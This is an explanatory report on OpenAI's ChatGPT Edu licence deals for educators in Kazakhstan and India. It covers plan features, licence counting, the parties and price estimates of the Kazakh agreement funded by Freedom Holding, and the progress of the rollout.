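# OpenAI's ChatGPT deals for educators in Kazakhstan and India

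## What is ChatGPT Edu, and whom is it meant for?

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. A user types a question or a task, and a large language model, a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text, produces the reply. Anyone can use a basic version for free. ChatGPT Edu is the version that OpenAI sells to educational institutions, which give their staff or students access to it.

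In 2025 OpenAI promised paid versions of ChatGPT to educators in India and Kazakhstan, among other countries. On 25 August OpenAI (2025) announced the Learning Accelerator, a programme of licences, training and research through which it planned to distribute about half a million ChatGPT licences to Indian educators and students within six months, at its own expense. On 6 November two Kazakh ministries, the telecommunications company Kazakhtelecom, the financial group Freedom Holding Corp. and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding in Washington. They agreed on at least 165,000 licences a year for three years, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and OpenAI sign Memorandum of understanding to advance ai-powered education*, and Freedom Holding pays for them. The Kazakh licences are for ChatGPT Edu. In its Indian announcement OpenAI wrote only of "ChatGPT licenses", without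 specifying the version.

### A product for universities

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Edu for universities in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Edu*, Oxford, Columbia, Arizona State and other universities had successfully used ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, and OpenAI wanted to offer whole campuses the same level of security and central control at an affordable price. In one early use, Christiane Reves, an assistant professor at Arizona State, was developing a chatbot that holds German conversations at each student's level. In another, students at the Wharton business school did their final reflection assignments by talking to a chatbot that drew on the course materials.

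Kazakhstan is using ChatGPT Edu well beyond universities. The national pilot includes schools, colleges and kindergartens, according to *ChatGPT Edu in Kazakhstan* (2026), an article on the Kazakh news site El.kz. Kindergarten teachers don't need help with research grants, one of the uses OpenAI had advertised to universities. But ChatGPT can help school teachers with most of the tasks it does for lecturers (drafting, summarising, translating and working through figures).

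### What a teacher does with it

*A free version of ChatGPT built for teachers* (OpenAI, 2025) includes some real requests from American teachers. One science teacher attached the goals of a physical science unit and asked for a 20-day plan of 55-minute classes, with a guiding question for each day and hands-on activities. An English teacher asked for seven sample answers to a reading task, ranging from extremely good to very poor, with reasons for each rating.

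The same approach works for a single lesson. Suppose the curriculum expects 13-year-olds to use density to predict whether an object will float.

1. The teacher uploads the relevant page of the curriculum and asks for a 45-minute lesson plan, with an experiment that needs only a kitchen scale, a measuring jug and water. If the group work in the draft looks too long, she asks for a shorter version.
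2. She asks for a test of eight questions with an answer key. One question might describe a block with a mass of 240 grams and a volume of 300 cubic centimetres and ask whether it floats in water. Its density is 240 ÷ 300 = 0.8 grams per cubic centimetre, below the 1.0 of water, so it floats.
3. She asks for an easier version of the same test. The block stays, but the question now prints the formula, asks for the density first, and only then asks about floating. Pupils work towards the same goal in smaller steps.
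4. After the test she uploads a spreadsheet of marks without names. With the data analysis tool, ChatGPT runs the calculations and shows which questions most of the class got wrong.

A teacher has to check all of ChatGPT's output, since a mistake in an answer key would reach the whole class. *ChatGPT Education*, a guide from the University of Tartu in Estonia, makes the user responsible for judging whether the output is accurate and relevant.

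OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026) analyzed messages from January to mid-July 2026 and found more about report cards and progress reports (about 900,000) than about lesson planning (about 800,000).

### What ChatGPT Edu adds

A teacher could do most of the density lesson with a free account, so the case for a paid licence depends on how the plans differ. Some of these differences have shrunk since the two countries made their deals. The table shows the terms as of late 2026, taken from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, *What is ChatGPT Plus?* and *ChatGPT for Teachers*, and from the University of Georgia's *ChatGPT Edu Plans and Features Comparison*.

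| | Free | Plus | ChatGPT Edu | ChatGPT for Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any individual | Any individual | People whom an institution invites | Verified staff of US schools |
| Price | None | $20 a month | $276 per person a year at the University of Georgia | None through June 2028 |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Luna | Wider choice than Free | Current models that administrators allow | OpenAI's flagship model |
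| Does OpenAI train models on the conversations? | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | No | Not by default |
| Central administration | No | No | Yes | Yes |

At Georgia's price, an Edu licence costs slightly more than a year of Plus ($240), although the university rates the two plans' usage limits as comparable. Compared with Plus, Edu mainly adds central control for the institution and stricter data terms. OpenAI also has ChatGPT Go, a cheap personal plan between Free and Plus that it first offered in India at ₹399 a month.

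Usage limits were once a strong reason to pay. In 2024 OpenAI advertised "significantly higher message limits" than in the free version. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI removed the limit on text chats for free accounts in August 2026. OpenAI kept separate limits on file uploads, image generation, voice and some other tools, and it does not publish the exact numbers. The physics teacher can therefore rewrite her test as often as she likes on a free account, but she may hit a limit when she uploads curriculum documents or analyses marks. In some countries she will also see advertisements.

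The choice of model is harder to compare because in ChatGPT Edu it depends on the institution. Each institution has a workspace, a closed area for its own members, and its administrators decide which models those members see. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* explains that administrators can set this for everyone or by role, and that GPT-6 Astra, a more powerful model than the everyday ones, is off until they enable it. A teacher may therefore have access to fewer models than a government's announcement of "OpenAI's latest models" suggests.

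Access to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, can also depend on payment. Tartu's basic licence included an everyday model, web search and the ability to build custom GPTs. Reasoning models required separate credits, at 10 per message, and a long research task used 50. In June 2026, the University of Illinois described a similar arrangement, with reasoning models available only to users who bought credits. Free accounts have meanwhile gained a "Think" button, though it uses a small model. Under terms like those at Illinois, an Edu licence without credits could therefore offer less access to reasoning than a free account.

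Custom GPTs, another selling point, are versions of ChatGPT with standing instructions and reference documents. The Kazakh government listed them among the benefits of the deal. Free and Plus users cannot create new ones. The physics teacher could store her rules in one (45 minutes, no laboratory, always an easier version with the formula printed) and share it with every colleague in her workspace.

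OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* lists 26 October 2026 as the date when most company workspaces can no longer create them and 11 December as the standard retirement date. Plugins, which combine instructions, files and connected apps, will replace them. The change applies to every plan, but Edu workspaces follow the dates in their own notices, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. Kazakh teachers who build custom GPTs early in the three-year term will probably have to move them.

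The remaining difference is the administrator controls, which no personal plan has. Administrators can let staff sign in with their usual work account, add and remove users automatically based on a staff directory, set permissions for groups, and restrict what members share. They also get usage reports showing how many messages each named person has sent, but not the text. OpenAI has a separate compliance tool for detailed logs. A ministry with tens of thousands of teachers would struggle without these controls, but a single teacher may hardly notice them unless a tool she wants is turned off.

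American school teachers can use ChatGPT for Teachers, which their Kazakh and Indian colleagues cannot. OpenAI launched it on 19 November 2025, thirteen days after the signing in Washington. It was to be free until June 2027, and OpenAI has since extended that to June 2028. Teachers can open a workspace themselves, without their employer buying anything, and invite colleagues from the same district. The plan has many of the same controls as ChatGPT Edu, but students may not join. OpenAI refers districts with more complex needs, such as a say in where it stores their data, to its sales team. By August 2026 OpenAI was working with more than 100 American school organisations to provide the plan and training to over 300,000 educators and staff.

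### Four ways to count licences

A licence gives one named person the right to use a paid version of ChatGPT for a set period. In a typical arrangement, the University of Tartu orders a licence for an employee, and OpenAI sends an invitation with a sign-in link to that person's work address. Colleagues cannot share a licence. It ends when the employee leaves or the contract runs out, which at Tartu was after one year.

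Between a government's announcement and a teacher's daily work, licences drop out at every step, so any figure needs a label.

- A promised licence exists only in an announcement or an agreement.
- An allotted licence has a name on it: someone has assigned it to a particular teacher, who may not have opened the invitation yet.
- An activated licence belongs to a teacher who has accepted the invitation and signed in.
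- A regularly used licence belongs to a teacher who keeps coming back.

OpenAI tracks much the same steps for its customers. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise workspace analytics guide* (2026) tells administrators to compare the number of seats purchased, enabled and activated with the number of weekly users, and to look for the step where people drop out. OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* defines a seat as enabled once the invitation is no longer pending, and as activated once its holder has sent at least one message, which is slightly stricter than signing in. A weekly active user is someone who sent at least one message in the last full week, from Sunday to Saturday, so even a teacher who asked only one question that week counts.

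If a region announces 1,000 ChatGPT licences, it might assign 800 of them, 600 teachers might sign in, and 250 might use ChatGPT in a given week. An official could truthfully report any of these four numbers, though the largest is four times the smallest. The figures of 165,000 for Kazakhstan and 500,000 for India were both originally counts of promised licences.

### How many teachers there are

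India had about 10.3 million school teachers, nearly 1.47 million schools and more than 247 million pupils in the 2025–26 school year, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Beyond the Numbers* (2026), a government summary of the national school census. In 2024–25, the school year before OpenAI's announcement, the country had 10,122,420 teachers, according to the ministry figure reported by Careers360. Half a million licences would cover just under 5% of those teachers if every licence went to a school teacher. The true share must be lower, because OpenAI also promised the licences to students and included technical colleges, whose staff the school census does not count.

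The share for Kazakhstan is an estimate from partial official counts. The education ministry counted 93,048 male teachers outside universities, including 76,502 in schools and 13,867 in colleges, El.kz reported. Colleges had a total staff of 38,684 teachers and 5,170 industrial trainers in 2025–26, according to the Bureau of National Statistics, so roughly 32% of college staff are men. If the proportion were the same in schools, they would employ about 240,000 teachers. The real number is probably larger, because schools usually employ a higher proportion of women than vocational colleges do. If one in five schoolteachers were men, the total would be about 380,000.

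With the colleges included, the total is between 285,000 and 425,000 people, so 165,000 licences would cover roughly 40% to 60% of them. The pilot also includes kindergarten teachers, and counting them would lower that share.

Comparing the deals by number of pupils avoids the guesswork. Kazakhstan had 3.9 million schoolchildren in 2025–26, according to Tengrinews' *Record number of schoolchildren recorded in Kazakhstan*, so the memorandum provides for one licence for every 24 pupils. India was promised about one for every 490. That is three times as many licences in total, but relative to the size of the school system, the Kazakh deal is about twenty times bigger.

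## What did Kazakhstan, OpenAI and Freedom Holding agree?

The Kazakh deal is based on the memorandum of 6 November 2025 and a later contract, the main agreement, between OpenAI, Freedom Holding and the Kazakh education technology company Bilim Group. The parties do not appear to have published either document. Outsiders know the terms only from press releases, ministry statements and interviews, which differ on how long the licences last and who gets them.

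### The memorandum

The parties signed the memorandum while President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev was visiting the United States. The Government of Kazakhstan listed five signatories: Kazakhtelecom, Freedom Holding, OpenAI, the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, and the Ministry of Science and Higher Education.

The Ministry of Education, which is responsible for schools, did not sign, although schools, colleges and kindergartens were to get most of the licences.

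The parties probably meant to keep 165,000 licences for "educators and staff" running for three years, since later official statements give 165,000 as the total. Read literally, the promise of yearly licences could instead mean a new group of 165,000 people each year, or 495,000 by the end.

A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend and leaves enforceable duties to a later contract. This one may contain some binding clauses, but the government described it only as laying "the foundation for long-term cooperation".

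On 7 November, Freedom Holding Corp. (2025) described the signing differently, as a "strategic agreement" between the government, OpenAI and itself. The list of parties is shorter partly because it counts the two ministries as one government, but it also omits Kazakhtelecom. The account leaves out the three-year term and gives the figure as 165,000 rather than "at least 165,000". In February 2026, the Cyprus Mail (2026) was still reporting a "tripartite agreement".

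The government's list is probably the right one. A second official text, *Kazakhstan and OpenAI Signed a Memorandum to Develop Education through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has the same five names. Freedom Holding's later account is also closer to the government's list. In August 2026 the company called the document a memorandum and named both ministries, though it still left out Kazakhtelecom.

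The three-year term is less well supported because only the government's side has stated it. Freedom Holding, which would have to pay for all three years, mentioned no term in either release.

Freedom Holding described the product in more detail than the government did. It promised teachers "unlimited uploads and research capabilities", connections to the learning software that institutions already use, and support in Kazakh and Russian. Unlimited research is hard to reconcile with the terms at the University of Tartu, where long research tasks required extra credits. Teachers in Kazakhstan would get it only if Freedom Holding also bought credits or negotiated different terms, and the company has not said whether it did either.

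### The main agreement

The main agreement became public in January 2026, when Kazakhstan joined Education for Countries, OpenAI's programme for governments. The Ministry of Science and Higher Education named OpenAI, Freedom Holding and Bilim Group as the parties but did not say when they signed. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins First Global Cohort of OpenAI Edu Initiative* dates the ministry's statement to 21 January, so the three companies presumably signed in the eleven weeks after the memorandum.

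Astana Hub, the state-backed technology park that receives some of the licences, published the fullest version of the official announcement. It includes these points:

- Educational institutions get the 165,000 licences free of charge.
- Private investment pays for the project, with no money from the state budget or external grants.
- OpenAI specialists help to run regular training sessions from January 2026.
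- Institutions get a secure workspace that complies with Kazakh law on information security and personal data.
- Teachers can use ChatGPT to draft marking criteria and feedback, but they make all decisions about grades themselves.

Some of these may be contract terms, and others may only be the government's plans for the project. The rule on grading, for example, looks more like education policy than a term a software supplier would agree to.

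The parties have not disclosed the price per licence, the start and end dates, whether Freedom Holding must pay for licences that nobody activates, or whether it can withdraw early.

No ministry is a party to the main agreement, so the Kazakh state seems to be receiving the licences without being OpenAI's customer. This makes the missing dates more important. The contract might run for three years or for one year at a time. If Freedom Holding stopped paying after the first year, the ministries might have only the memorandum to rely on.

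### Who does what

The table combines the two lists of signatories with the tasks that the parties have described in public.

| | Signed the memorandum | Party to the main agreement | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom Holding | Yes | Yes | Pays for the licences |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Supplies ChatGPT Edu and support in Kazakh and Russian; helps with training |
| Bilim Group | No | Yes | Connects ChatGPT Edu to the education system; helps develop teaching methods |
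| Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development | Yes | No | Coordinates, with the rest of the government |
| Ministry of Science and Higher Education | Yes | No | Coordinates, with the rest of the government |
| Ministry of Education | No | No | Agreed to the division of licences |
| Kazakhtelecom | Yes | No | No known task |

Freedom Holding used "coordination" to mean that the government would organise the work across public bodies and educational institutions, and fit it into national teaching frameworks and teachers' professional development. The Ministry of Education did not sign, but it had a say. Timur Turlov, Freedom Holding's founder and chief executive, said that the ministries of science, education and digital development had agreed to the division of licences, according to *Timur Turlov explained how OpenAI licenses will be distributed for Kazakhstan* (2026).

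OpenAI's role goes somewhat beyond supplying software. In The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Moves Early on AI in Education Through OpenAI Partnership*, Valerie Focke, who leads OpenAI's education work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, described a phased rollout that starts with educators and includes research alongside it. She wanted the research to cover effects on learning and longer-term economic results. It is unclear whether the main agreement obliges anyone to do the research.

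### Bilim Group

The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 30 countries with a high level of AI*, a ministry statement from June 2026, describes Bilim Group as the "technology integration partner". The company oversees the integration of OpenAI's technology into the education system and contributes to methods for using AI in schools, colleges and universities. Bilim UpSkill, one of its initiatives, organised the OpenAI delegation's visit that month.

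Freedom Holding originally planned for all educators to access ChatGPT Edu through BilimClass, Bilim Group's electronic class register. Teachers already use BilimClass to organise their school work, so the project would not need a new way to reach them. About 315,000 teachers and 2.3 million pupils use it, according to company figures in *Тимур Турлов*, an article in the Atyrau weekly newspaper Ак Жайык.

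However, the company's products are more widely used in schools than in colleges. By September 2026, about 7,200 of the country's 8,048 schools (roughly nine in ten) used at least one of them, compared with 268 of 763 colleges (about a third). More than 100 universities were also customers, but a school register is an odd way to reach university lecturers, and Freedom Holding did not explain how that would work.

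Turlov, whose company pays for the licences, already owned part of Bilim Group, the business that would carry out the rollout, when his company signed the memorandum. Ак Жайык, citing Forbes Kazakhstan, reports that his indirect stake, held through a private company, was 12.5% on 1 October 2024 and 17.5% a year later, five weeks before the signing. Bilim Group's founder, Rauan Kenzhekhanuly, still had a majority on the later date, with 53.98%.

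Freedom Holding has since taken control of Bilim Group. Freedom Holding Corp. (2026) announced on 6 August 2026 that the competition authority had approved its purchase of a stake. It paid $19.815 million for 60% of the company, and the deal closed on 9 September, according to Forbes.kz's *В какую сумму обошлась Турлову доля в Bilim Group* (2026), which cites Freedom Holding's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Freedom Holding Corp. (2026) had already described the purchase as complete in its quarterly results of 10 August, but the September date is more reliable because it comes from the formal filing.

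Turlov has said that he and Kenzhekhanuly agreed on the takeover about two years before it was completed, which would be roughly a year before the memorandum. In its January statement, the science ministry called Bilim Group a "regional partner" and did not mention Turlov's stake or the planned purchase.

Bilim Group was an obvious candidate because most schools already use its products, but the ministries have not explained how the parties chose it. Since September, Bilim Group has been a subsidiary of Freedom Holding, which leaves OpenAI as the only independent company among the three parties to the main agreement. If the rollout goes badly, Freedom Holding will have a financial interest in making Bilim Group's work look good, as well as in getting what it paid for.

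### Kazakhtelecom

Kazakhtelecom does not appear to have committed to anything specific by signing. The government listed the company among the signatories without giving it a task, and it is not a party to the main agreement.

Kazakhtelecom does have a large role elsewhere in Kazakh education. In a sharply critical newspaper article, *Дети по тарифу* ("Children at a Tariff"), Киселёв (2026) reports that in January 2025 the state put the company in charge of the national education database for five years, without a tender. The company has built a platform called OQU on top of the database and offers the platform to schools and colleges for 375,000 tenge (about $840) a month each.

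The memorandum may therefore have covered some future connection between ChatGPT Edu and the national database, or equally internet access for schools. Both are guesses, because Киселёв does not mention OpenAI.

Kazakhtelecom and Bilim Group also seem to compete for some of the same business. Bilim Group's SmartNation product automates school administration and public services in education, and parents used OQU in summer 2026 to enrol children in the first year of school. The parties chose BilimClass rather than OQU to provide access to ChatGPT Edu, which makes Kazakhtelecom's role in the project even less clear.

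### Who gets the licences

Astana Hub gives the exact allocation:

| Group | Licences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers in preschool, secondary, technical and vocational education | 100,000 | 60.6% |
| Teaching and administrative staff in higher and postgraduate education | 62,800 | 38.1% |
| Members of the Astana Hub ecosystem | 2,200 | 1.3% |

Turlov gave slightly rounder numbers in February 2026: 62,000 for higher education and "more than 2,000" for Astana Hub.

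Under this division, 100,000 licences would cover only 24% to 35% of the country's school and college teachers, and kindergarten teachers have to share them too. All 165,000 would cover roughly half of the school and college teachers. Turlov's remark that "each teacher will receive a smart assistant" cannot be literally true, because BilimClass alone has three times as many teachers as there are licences for this group.

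Universities get more than a third of the licences, although they employ far fewer teachers than schools. One possible reason is that the universities' ministry signed the memorandum and the schools' ministry did not. A simpler possible reason is that, according to the official descriptions, the university share includes administrative staff, while the share for schools, colleges and kindergartens is for teachers only.

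The common phrase "165,000 educators" is also not quite right, because the figure includes university administrators, who are not educators in the usual sense, and some learners who receive licences through Astana Hub. Astana Hub's managing director, Valeriya Tyo, said access would help students of the Tech Orda training programme and of Tomorrow School, where participants teach one another.

In June 2026 the science ministry said that educational organisations, teachers, students and researchers across the country had received the 165,000 licences, according to Forbes.kz's *OpenAI запустила в Казахстане масштабный проект* (2026). In its statement about the same OpenAI visit, the digital ministry still described the recipients as 165,000 educators.

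If the science ministry meant only the students at Astana Hub, the difference is small, because they hold at most 2,200 licences. But if universities are also passing licences on to their students, as many as 65,000, or 39% of the total, could be going to people outside the teaching profession. Neither ministry has published a count of licences by type of user.

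## Who pays for the Kazakh licences, and why?

Freedom Holding pays for all 165,000 licences, but neither it nor OpenAI has announced the price. Judging by other prices for ChatGPT Edu, the cost is between $4 million and $46 million a year, probably in the lower half. Freedom Holding presents the deal as help for teachers, but it also has commercial reasons to pay, above all a planned $2 billion AI data centre that it can hardly build without the government's goodwill.

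### Freedom Holding and Timur Turlov

Timur Turlov founded the brokerage Freedom Finance in Kazakhstan in 2011. In 2015 he began moving his companies into BMB Munai, a Kazakh energy company registered in the United States, which became Freedom Holding Corp. The group listed on Nasdaq in 2019, bought a small Kazakh bank in 2020 and sold its Russian business in 2023, according to Freedom Holding's *Annual Report 2026* (2026). Turlov is its chief executive, chairman and majority shareholder.

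Most of the group's revenue comes from banking, brokerage and insurance. The group also delivers groceries, sells cinema and air tickets, and is building telecommunications and streaming businesses. Its Kazakh bank had just over 5 million customers in March 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, in a country of about 20 million people. The group also had about 1.1 million insurance customers and 858,000 brokerage accounts, though one person can appear in several of these counts. Its SuperApp, which combines banking, shopping and some government services, had 2.59 million monthly users.

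Freedom Holding had revenue of $2.19 billion and net income of $153.3 million in fiscal 2026, which ended in March 2026. Its net income varies a lot. It was $378.5 million in fiscal 2024 and $76.2 million in fiscal 2025. The company earned another $77.7 million in the six months to September 2026 (Freedom Holding, 2026).

The group also depends heavily on one client, which is a risk for a promise meant to last three years. A market maker, a firm that takes the other side of customers' share trades, provided 71% of the group's fee and commission income in fiscal 2026.

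### What the accounts show

The cost of the licences could appear in at least two places in the company's accounts. The company defines sponsorship as support for an activity "in exchange for brand visibility" and reports it together with advertising, which came to a combined $103.3 million in fiscal 2026. Charity and software support fall under general and administrative expense, which totalled $222.3 million that year. In the annual report, management explains the year's changes in both totals without mentioning OpenAI.

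ChatGPT Edu is also missing from the annual report's list of social projects, although the list includes items as small as ten scholarships at a university in Karaganda. Perhaps the company had paid little by March 2026, or it does not consider the licences a social project.

Some of the company's published totals are easy to mistake for the price:

- Freedom Holding (2025) spent $51 million on sponsorships in fiscal 2025, with the largest sums going to the Kazakhstan Chess Federation and the QJ League, a youth football competition. That year ended seven months before the memorandum.
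- The group's charitable foundation, Freedom Shapagat, allotted $18.8 million to "sustainable development projects" between October and December 2025. The memorandum dates from the same quarter, but DKNews.kz's *Freedom Holding Earns $1.7 Billion in 9 Months* lists the OpenAI deal separately.
- For the whole of fiscal 2026, the foundation's total was $61.1 million, according to Freedom Holding (2026).

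Freedom Shapagat is supposed to coordinate all the group's sponsorship and charity, so some of the licence money may have passed through it, though the company has not said so.

Freedom Holding's quarterly figures allow a rough check on the price. The group reported $88.6 million of advertising and sponsorship for the nine months to December 2025. That leaves $14.7 million of the full-year figure for January to March 2026, the quarter in which training for the project was due to start. About $6 million of this involved related parties, meaning people or organisations with ties to the company or its management. The remaining $8.7 million had to cover all the group's other advertising and sponsorship.

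At $20 a month each, 165,000 licences would have cost $9.9 million for that quarter, more than the whole remainder. So if Freedom Holding booked a full quarter of licences as sponsorship, it must have paid less than $20 a month for each. But it may have started paying later, or booked the cost under general and administrative expense, which was about $63 million that quarter, easily large enough to include it.

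### An estimate of the price

The yearly cost is the number of licences × the monthly price × 12. The best available reference point for the monthly price is the University of Georgia's price of $276 a year, or $23 a month. The other prices in the table are assumptions.

| Monthly price per licence | Cost per year | Cost over three years | Yearly cost as a share of fiscal 2026 net income |
|---|---|---|---|
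| $2 (assumed) | $3.96 million | $11.9 million | 2.6% |
| $5 (assumed) | $9.9 million | $29.7 million | 6.5% |
| $10 (assumed) | $19.8 million | $59.4 million | 12.9% |
| $20 (assumed) | $39.6 million | $118.8 million | 25.8% |
| $23 (University of Georgia) | $45.5 million | $136.6 million | 29.7% |

Freedom Holding probably pays well below Georgia's price. A customer that orders 165,000 licences at once can expect a discount, and OpenAI has given up revenue to reach teachers in the United States and India. The price seems most likely to be between $2 and $10 per licence a month, or roughly $4 million to $20 million a year in total, but this is a guess.

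The total cost could exceed the price of the licences. The promised unlimited research might require extra credits, and someone also has to pay for Bilim Group's work on the rollout. But the total would be lower if OpenAI charged only for activated licences.

The company could afford the licences even at the highest price in the table, but they would then be one of its largest commitments outside its main business. At $2 a month, they would cost less than 0.2% of its revenue.

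### Why would a financial company pay?

Turlov's stated reason is that ChatGPT will take over routine tasks and leave teachers more time for children. In *Timur Turlov explained how OpenAI licenses will be distributed for Kazakhstan*, he said he expected "a kind of quantum leap forward" for the education system.

His company does have a record of paying for education. It supports Teach for Qazaqstan, which trains teachers, and awards grants that cover students' tuition at regional universities. It has also sponsored a competition that selects rural pupils for three years of free preparation for scholarship programmes. None of these brings in much obvious business, so a charitable motive is believable.

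However, some of the group's giving goes to organisations connected to Turlov. Related parties accounted for $27.2 million, or about a quarter, of its advertising and sponsorship in fiscal 2026. The company funds the Kazakhstan Chess Federation, where Turlov has a management position, and a youth football league that he owns through his private holding company. The licences partly fit this pattern because he previously held a stake in Bilim Group.

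The deal also brings publicity, mainly in Kazakhstan. On the website of its Kazakh brokerage, Freedom Holding called the agreement "a significant milestone" of the quarter. The group's two New York releases on the same results left it out. In one of them (Freedom Holding, 2026), Turlov told investors that NVIDIA, Amazon and Microsoft were taking part in the company's projects, but he did not mention OpenAI. Shareholders probably care little about a modest expense that brings in no direct revenue. The association with teachers and a famous American company matters more to a bank that wants millions of Kazakhs to trust it with their money.

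Winning customers is another plausible motive, though the licences alone would not win many. Freedom Bank already offers employers, including those in education, branded cards to which they can pay staff salaries. It also has a prepaid card for children aged 5 to 18, with links to educational platforms and cashback for good grades. The annual report describes the aim as "fostering customer loyalty among the next generation".

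But even if all 165,000 licence holders opened accounts, the bank would gain only about 3% more customers, and it added 2.5 million in a year without them. Bilim Group's class register, with its millions of pupils, offers far more potential customers. An October 2026 article in Ак Жайык is headlined "how educational technologies expand Freedom Holding's business". The licences may be useful mainly because they make Bilim Group's products more attractive to schools. There is no sign that Freedom Holding uses teachers' ChatGPT accounts for marketing.

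### The data centre with NVIDIA

Freedom Holding has the most to gain from good relations with the government. In November 2025, the same month as the OpenAI deal, it signed a non-binding memorandum with the American AI chip maker NVIDIA and the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development on a large AI data centre. The ministry also signed the OpenAI memorandum.

The company puts the initial investment at about $2 billion, thirteen times its net income for fiscal 2026, and wants outside lenders or investors to provide much of it. In February 2026 Turlov said the feasibility study and financial model were still being prepared. One possible site was the Data Center Valley in Ekibastuz, a special zone he considered favourable for such projects.

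The state could help or hinder the project because it influences where the centre can be built and on what terms, and it could become a major customer. At a meeting of the president's Foreign Investors' Council, the ministry, Freedom Holding and the American bank Citi signed a further memorandum on the project. They want the centre to serve the public sector as well as researchers and businesses, according to gov.kz's *Kazakhstan Plans to Establish a World-Class Artificial Intelligence Cluster*.

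Turlov's speech at that signing is the best evidence of a link between the two projects. He said the memorandum put the president's AI policy into practice, and that his company's experience working with NVIDIA and OpenAI would help it succeed. So he has already used the teachers' licences as a credential for the data centre.

Some reports, such as IntelliNews' *Net income at Freedom Holding Corp more than doubles in fiscal 2026*, present the OpenAI agreement as part of the $2 billion project. This is probably a mistake, because Turlov described the two as separate agreements, and the NVIDIA memorandum has different parties.

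The possible returns are much larger than the cost of the licences. Turlov told investors that telecommunications, including the data centres, could bring in several billion dollars in revenue in the coming years, according to a promotional article on VG-news.ru. Three years of ChatGPT Edu would cost between 0.6% and 7% of the planned $2 billion, so the gift could pay for itself if it made official support even slightly more likely.

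The project was still attracting attention in October 2026, when NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Kazakhstan for the first time and met Turlov. According to CNews' *Тимур Турлов встретился с главой Nvidia* (2026), Huang said the country could become a centre for AI computing.

Freedom Holding would have reason to stay on good terms with the government even without the data centre. Its bank and insurers need licences, and its app draws on state databases. Regulation can also be expensive. In fiscal 2026 its written insurance premiums fell by $157 million, or 24%, mainly because of a legal cap on the commissions insurers pay agents for loan-linked policies.

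Of the commercial motives, gaining good standing with the government has the best support. It fits the timing and Turlov's own words, and it would make sense at any price in the table. But there is no evidence that officials promised anything in return for the licences, and the company may have supported the government's education policy because it agrees with that policy.

### What private funding changes

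A ministry that wanted 165,000 licences would normally have to budget for them, invite bids and disclose the price. Because Freedom Holding is the buyer, the ministries may avoid all of this. The parties have not said whether anyone compared ChatGPT Edu with rival products from companies such as Google or Microsoft.

The arrangement has advantages for the state. By the estimate above, it saves between $12 million and $137 million over three years, if the ministries would otherwise have bought the same licences. It is also quick, as training was due to start about two months after the signing in Washington. If teachers turn out not to want ChatGPT, Freedom Holding will have wasted its own money rather than the taxpayers'. The ministries could use these years to find out whether the tool is worth buying.

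Public money would not have guaranteed an open competition either, as the untendered choice of Kazakhtelecom to run the national education database shows.

Teachers and officials spend paid working hours on the project, a cost that doesn't appear in any budget line. If each of the 165,000 recipients spent ten hours on training, the total would be 1.65 million hours.

The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development also has a conflict of interest, because it helps coordinate a gift from a company whose $2 billion project it has to deal with. Even if nobody does anything improper, officials may find it awkward to criticise a poor rollout or turn down an unfavourable proposal for the data centre. A tender would have given them some distance from the company.

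Without knowing the price, nobody outside the deal can judge whether the licences are good value or whether the same money would have helped schools more if spent another way. The ministries may not know the price either, since they are not parties to the main agreement. Not knowing it would weaken their position if they ever had to negotiate with OpenAI on their own.

Prices for some of Turlov's other projects are public. For example, his company put $2.72 million into an AI centre at SDU University, according to the Russian news site Dni.ru. OpenAI may want to keep the price of the licences secret because other governments would ask for the same discount. But the ministries could have required the price and end date to be published as a condition of accepting the gift, at no cost to the budget.

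## How far has the rollout in Kazakhstan got?

By June 2026, Kazakhstan's science ministry was reporting that all 165,000 licences had been distributed. But neither the ministries nor Bilim Group appears to have published how many teachers have signed in to ChatGPT Edu or how many still use it. The most concrete evidence of delivery is a count of about 5,000 licences in one region.

### From promise to delivery

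The table sorts the official figures by the kind of licence they count. None of them measures regular use.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2025 | Signatories of the memorandum | At least 165,000 a year | Promised licences |
| Late November 2025 | Science minister | 40,000 educators and several thousand students | Promised access |
| January 2026 | Science ministry | 165,000 | Promised licences |
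| March 2026 | Ministry of Education | 200,000 teachers during 2026 | A target |
| March 2026 | Ministry of Education | 100,000 | Licences divided among institutions |
| Spring 2026 | Launch announcement | 165,000 | Promised licences |
| June 2026 | Science ministry | 165,000 "provided" | Allotted licences at most |
| June 2026 | Digital ministry | 165,000 educators "being granted access" | Allotment still under way |
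| August 2026 | Atyrau region | About 5,000 | Allotted licences, perhaps activated |
| 19 November 2026 | President Tokayev | No number | University teachers with access |

The plans grew quickly at first. Three weeks after the signing, the science minister, Sayasat Nurbek, was planning a pilot for 40,000 educators and several thousand students at universities and colleges, according to Maqsut Narikbayev University's *MNU to Join the ChatGPT Edu Educational Platform* (2025). By January, the university share alone was 62,800 licences. In Times Higher Education's *Kazakhstan bets on AI in attempt to upend academic hierarchies* (2026), Nurbek promised every professor and teacher "their own ChatGPT for education". That may be possible in universities, but schools have far too few licences.

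The start date is also unclear. A government notice of 22 January, *Kazakhstan Becomes First in Central Asia to Implement ChatGPT Edu in Education* (2026), described joining OpenAI's programme as the beginning of "systemic integration". Seven weeks later, El.kz reported that the country was still preparing for the pilot's official launch.

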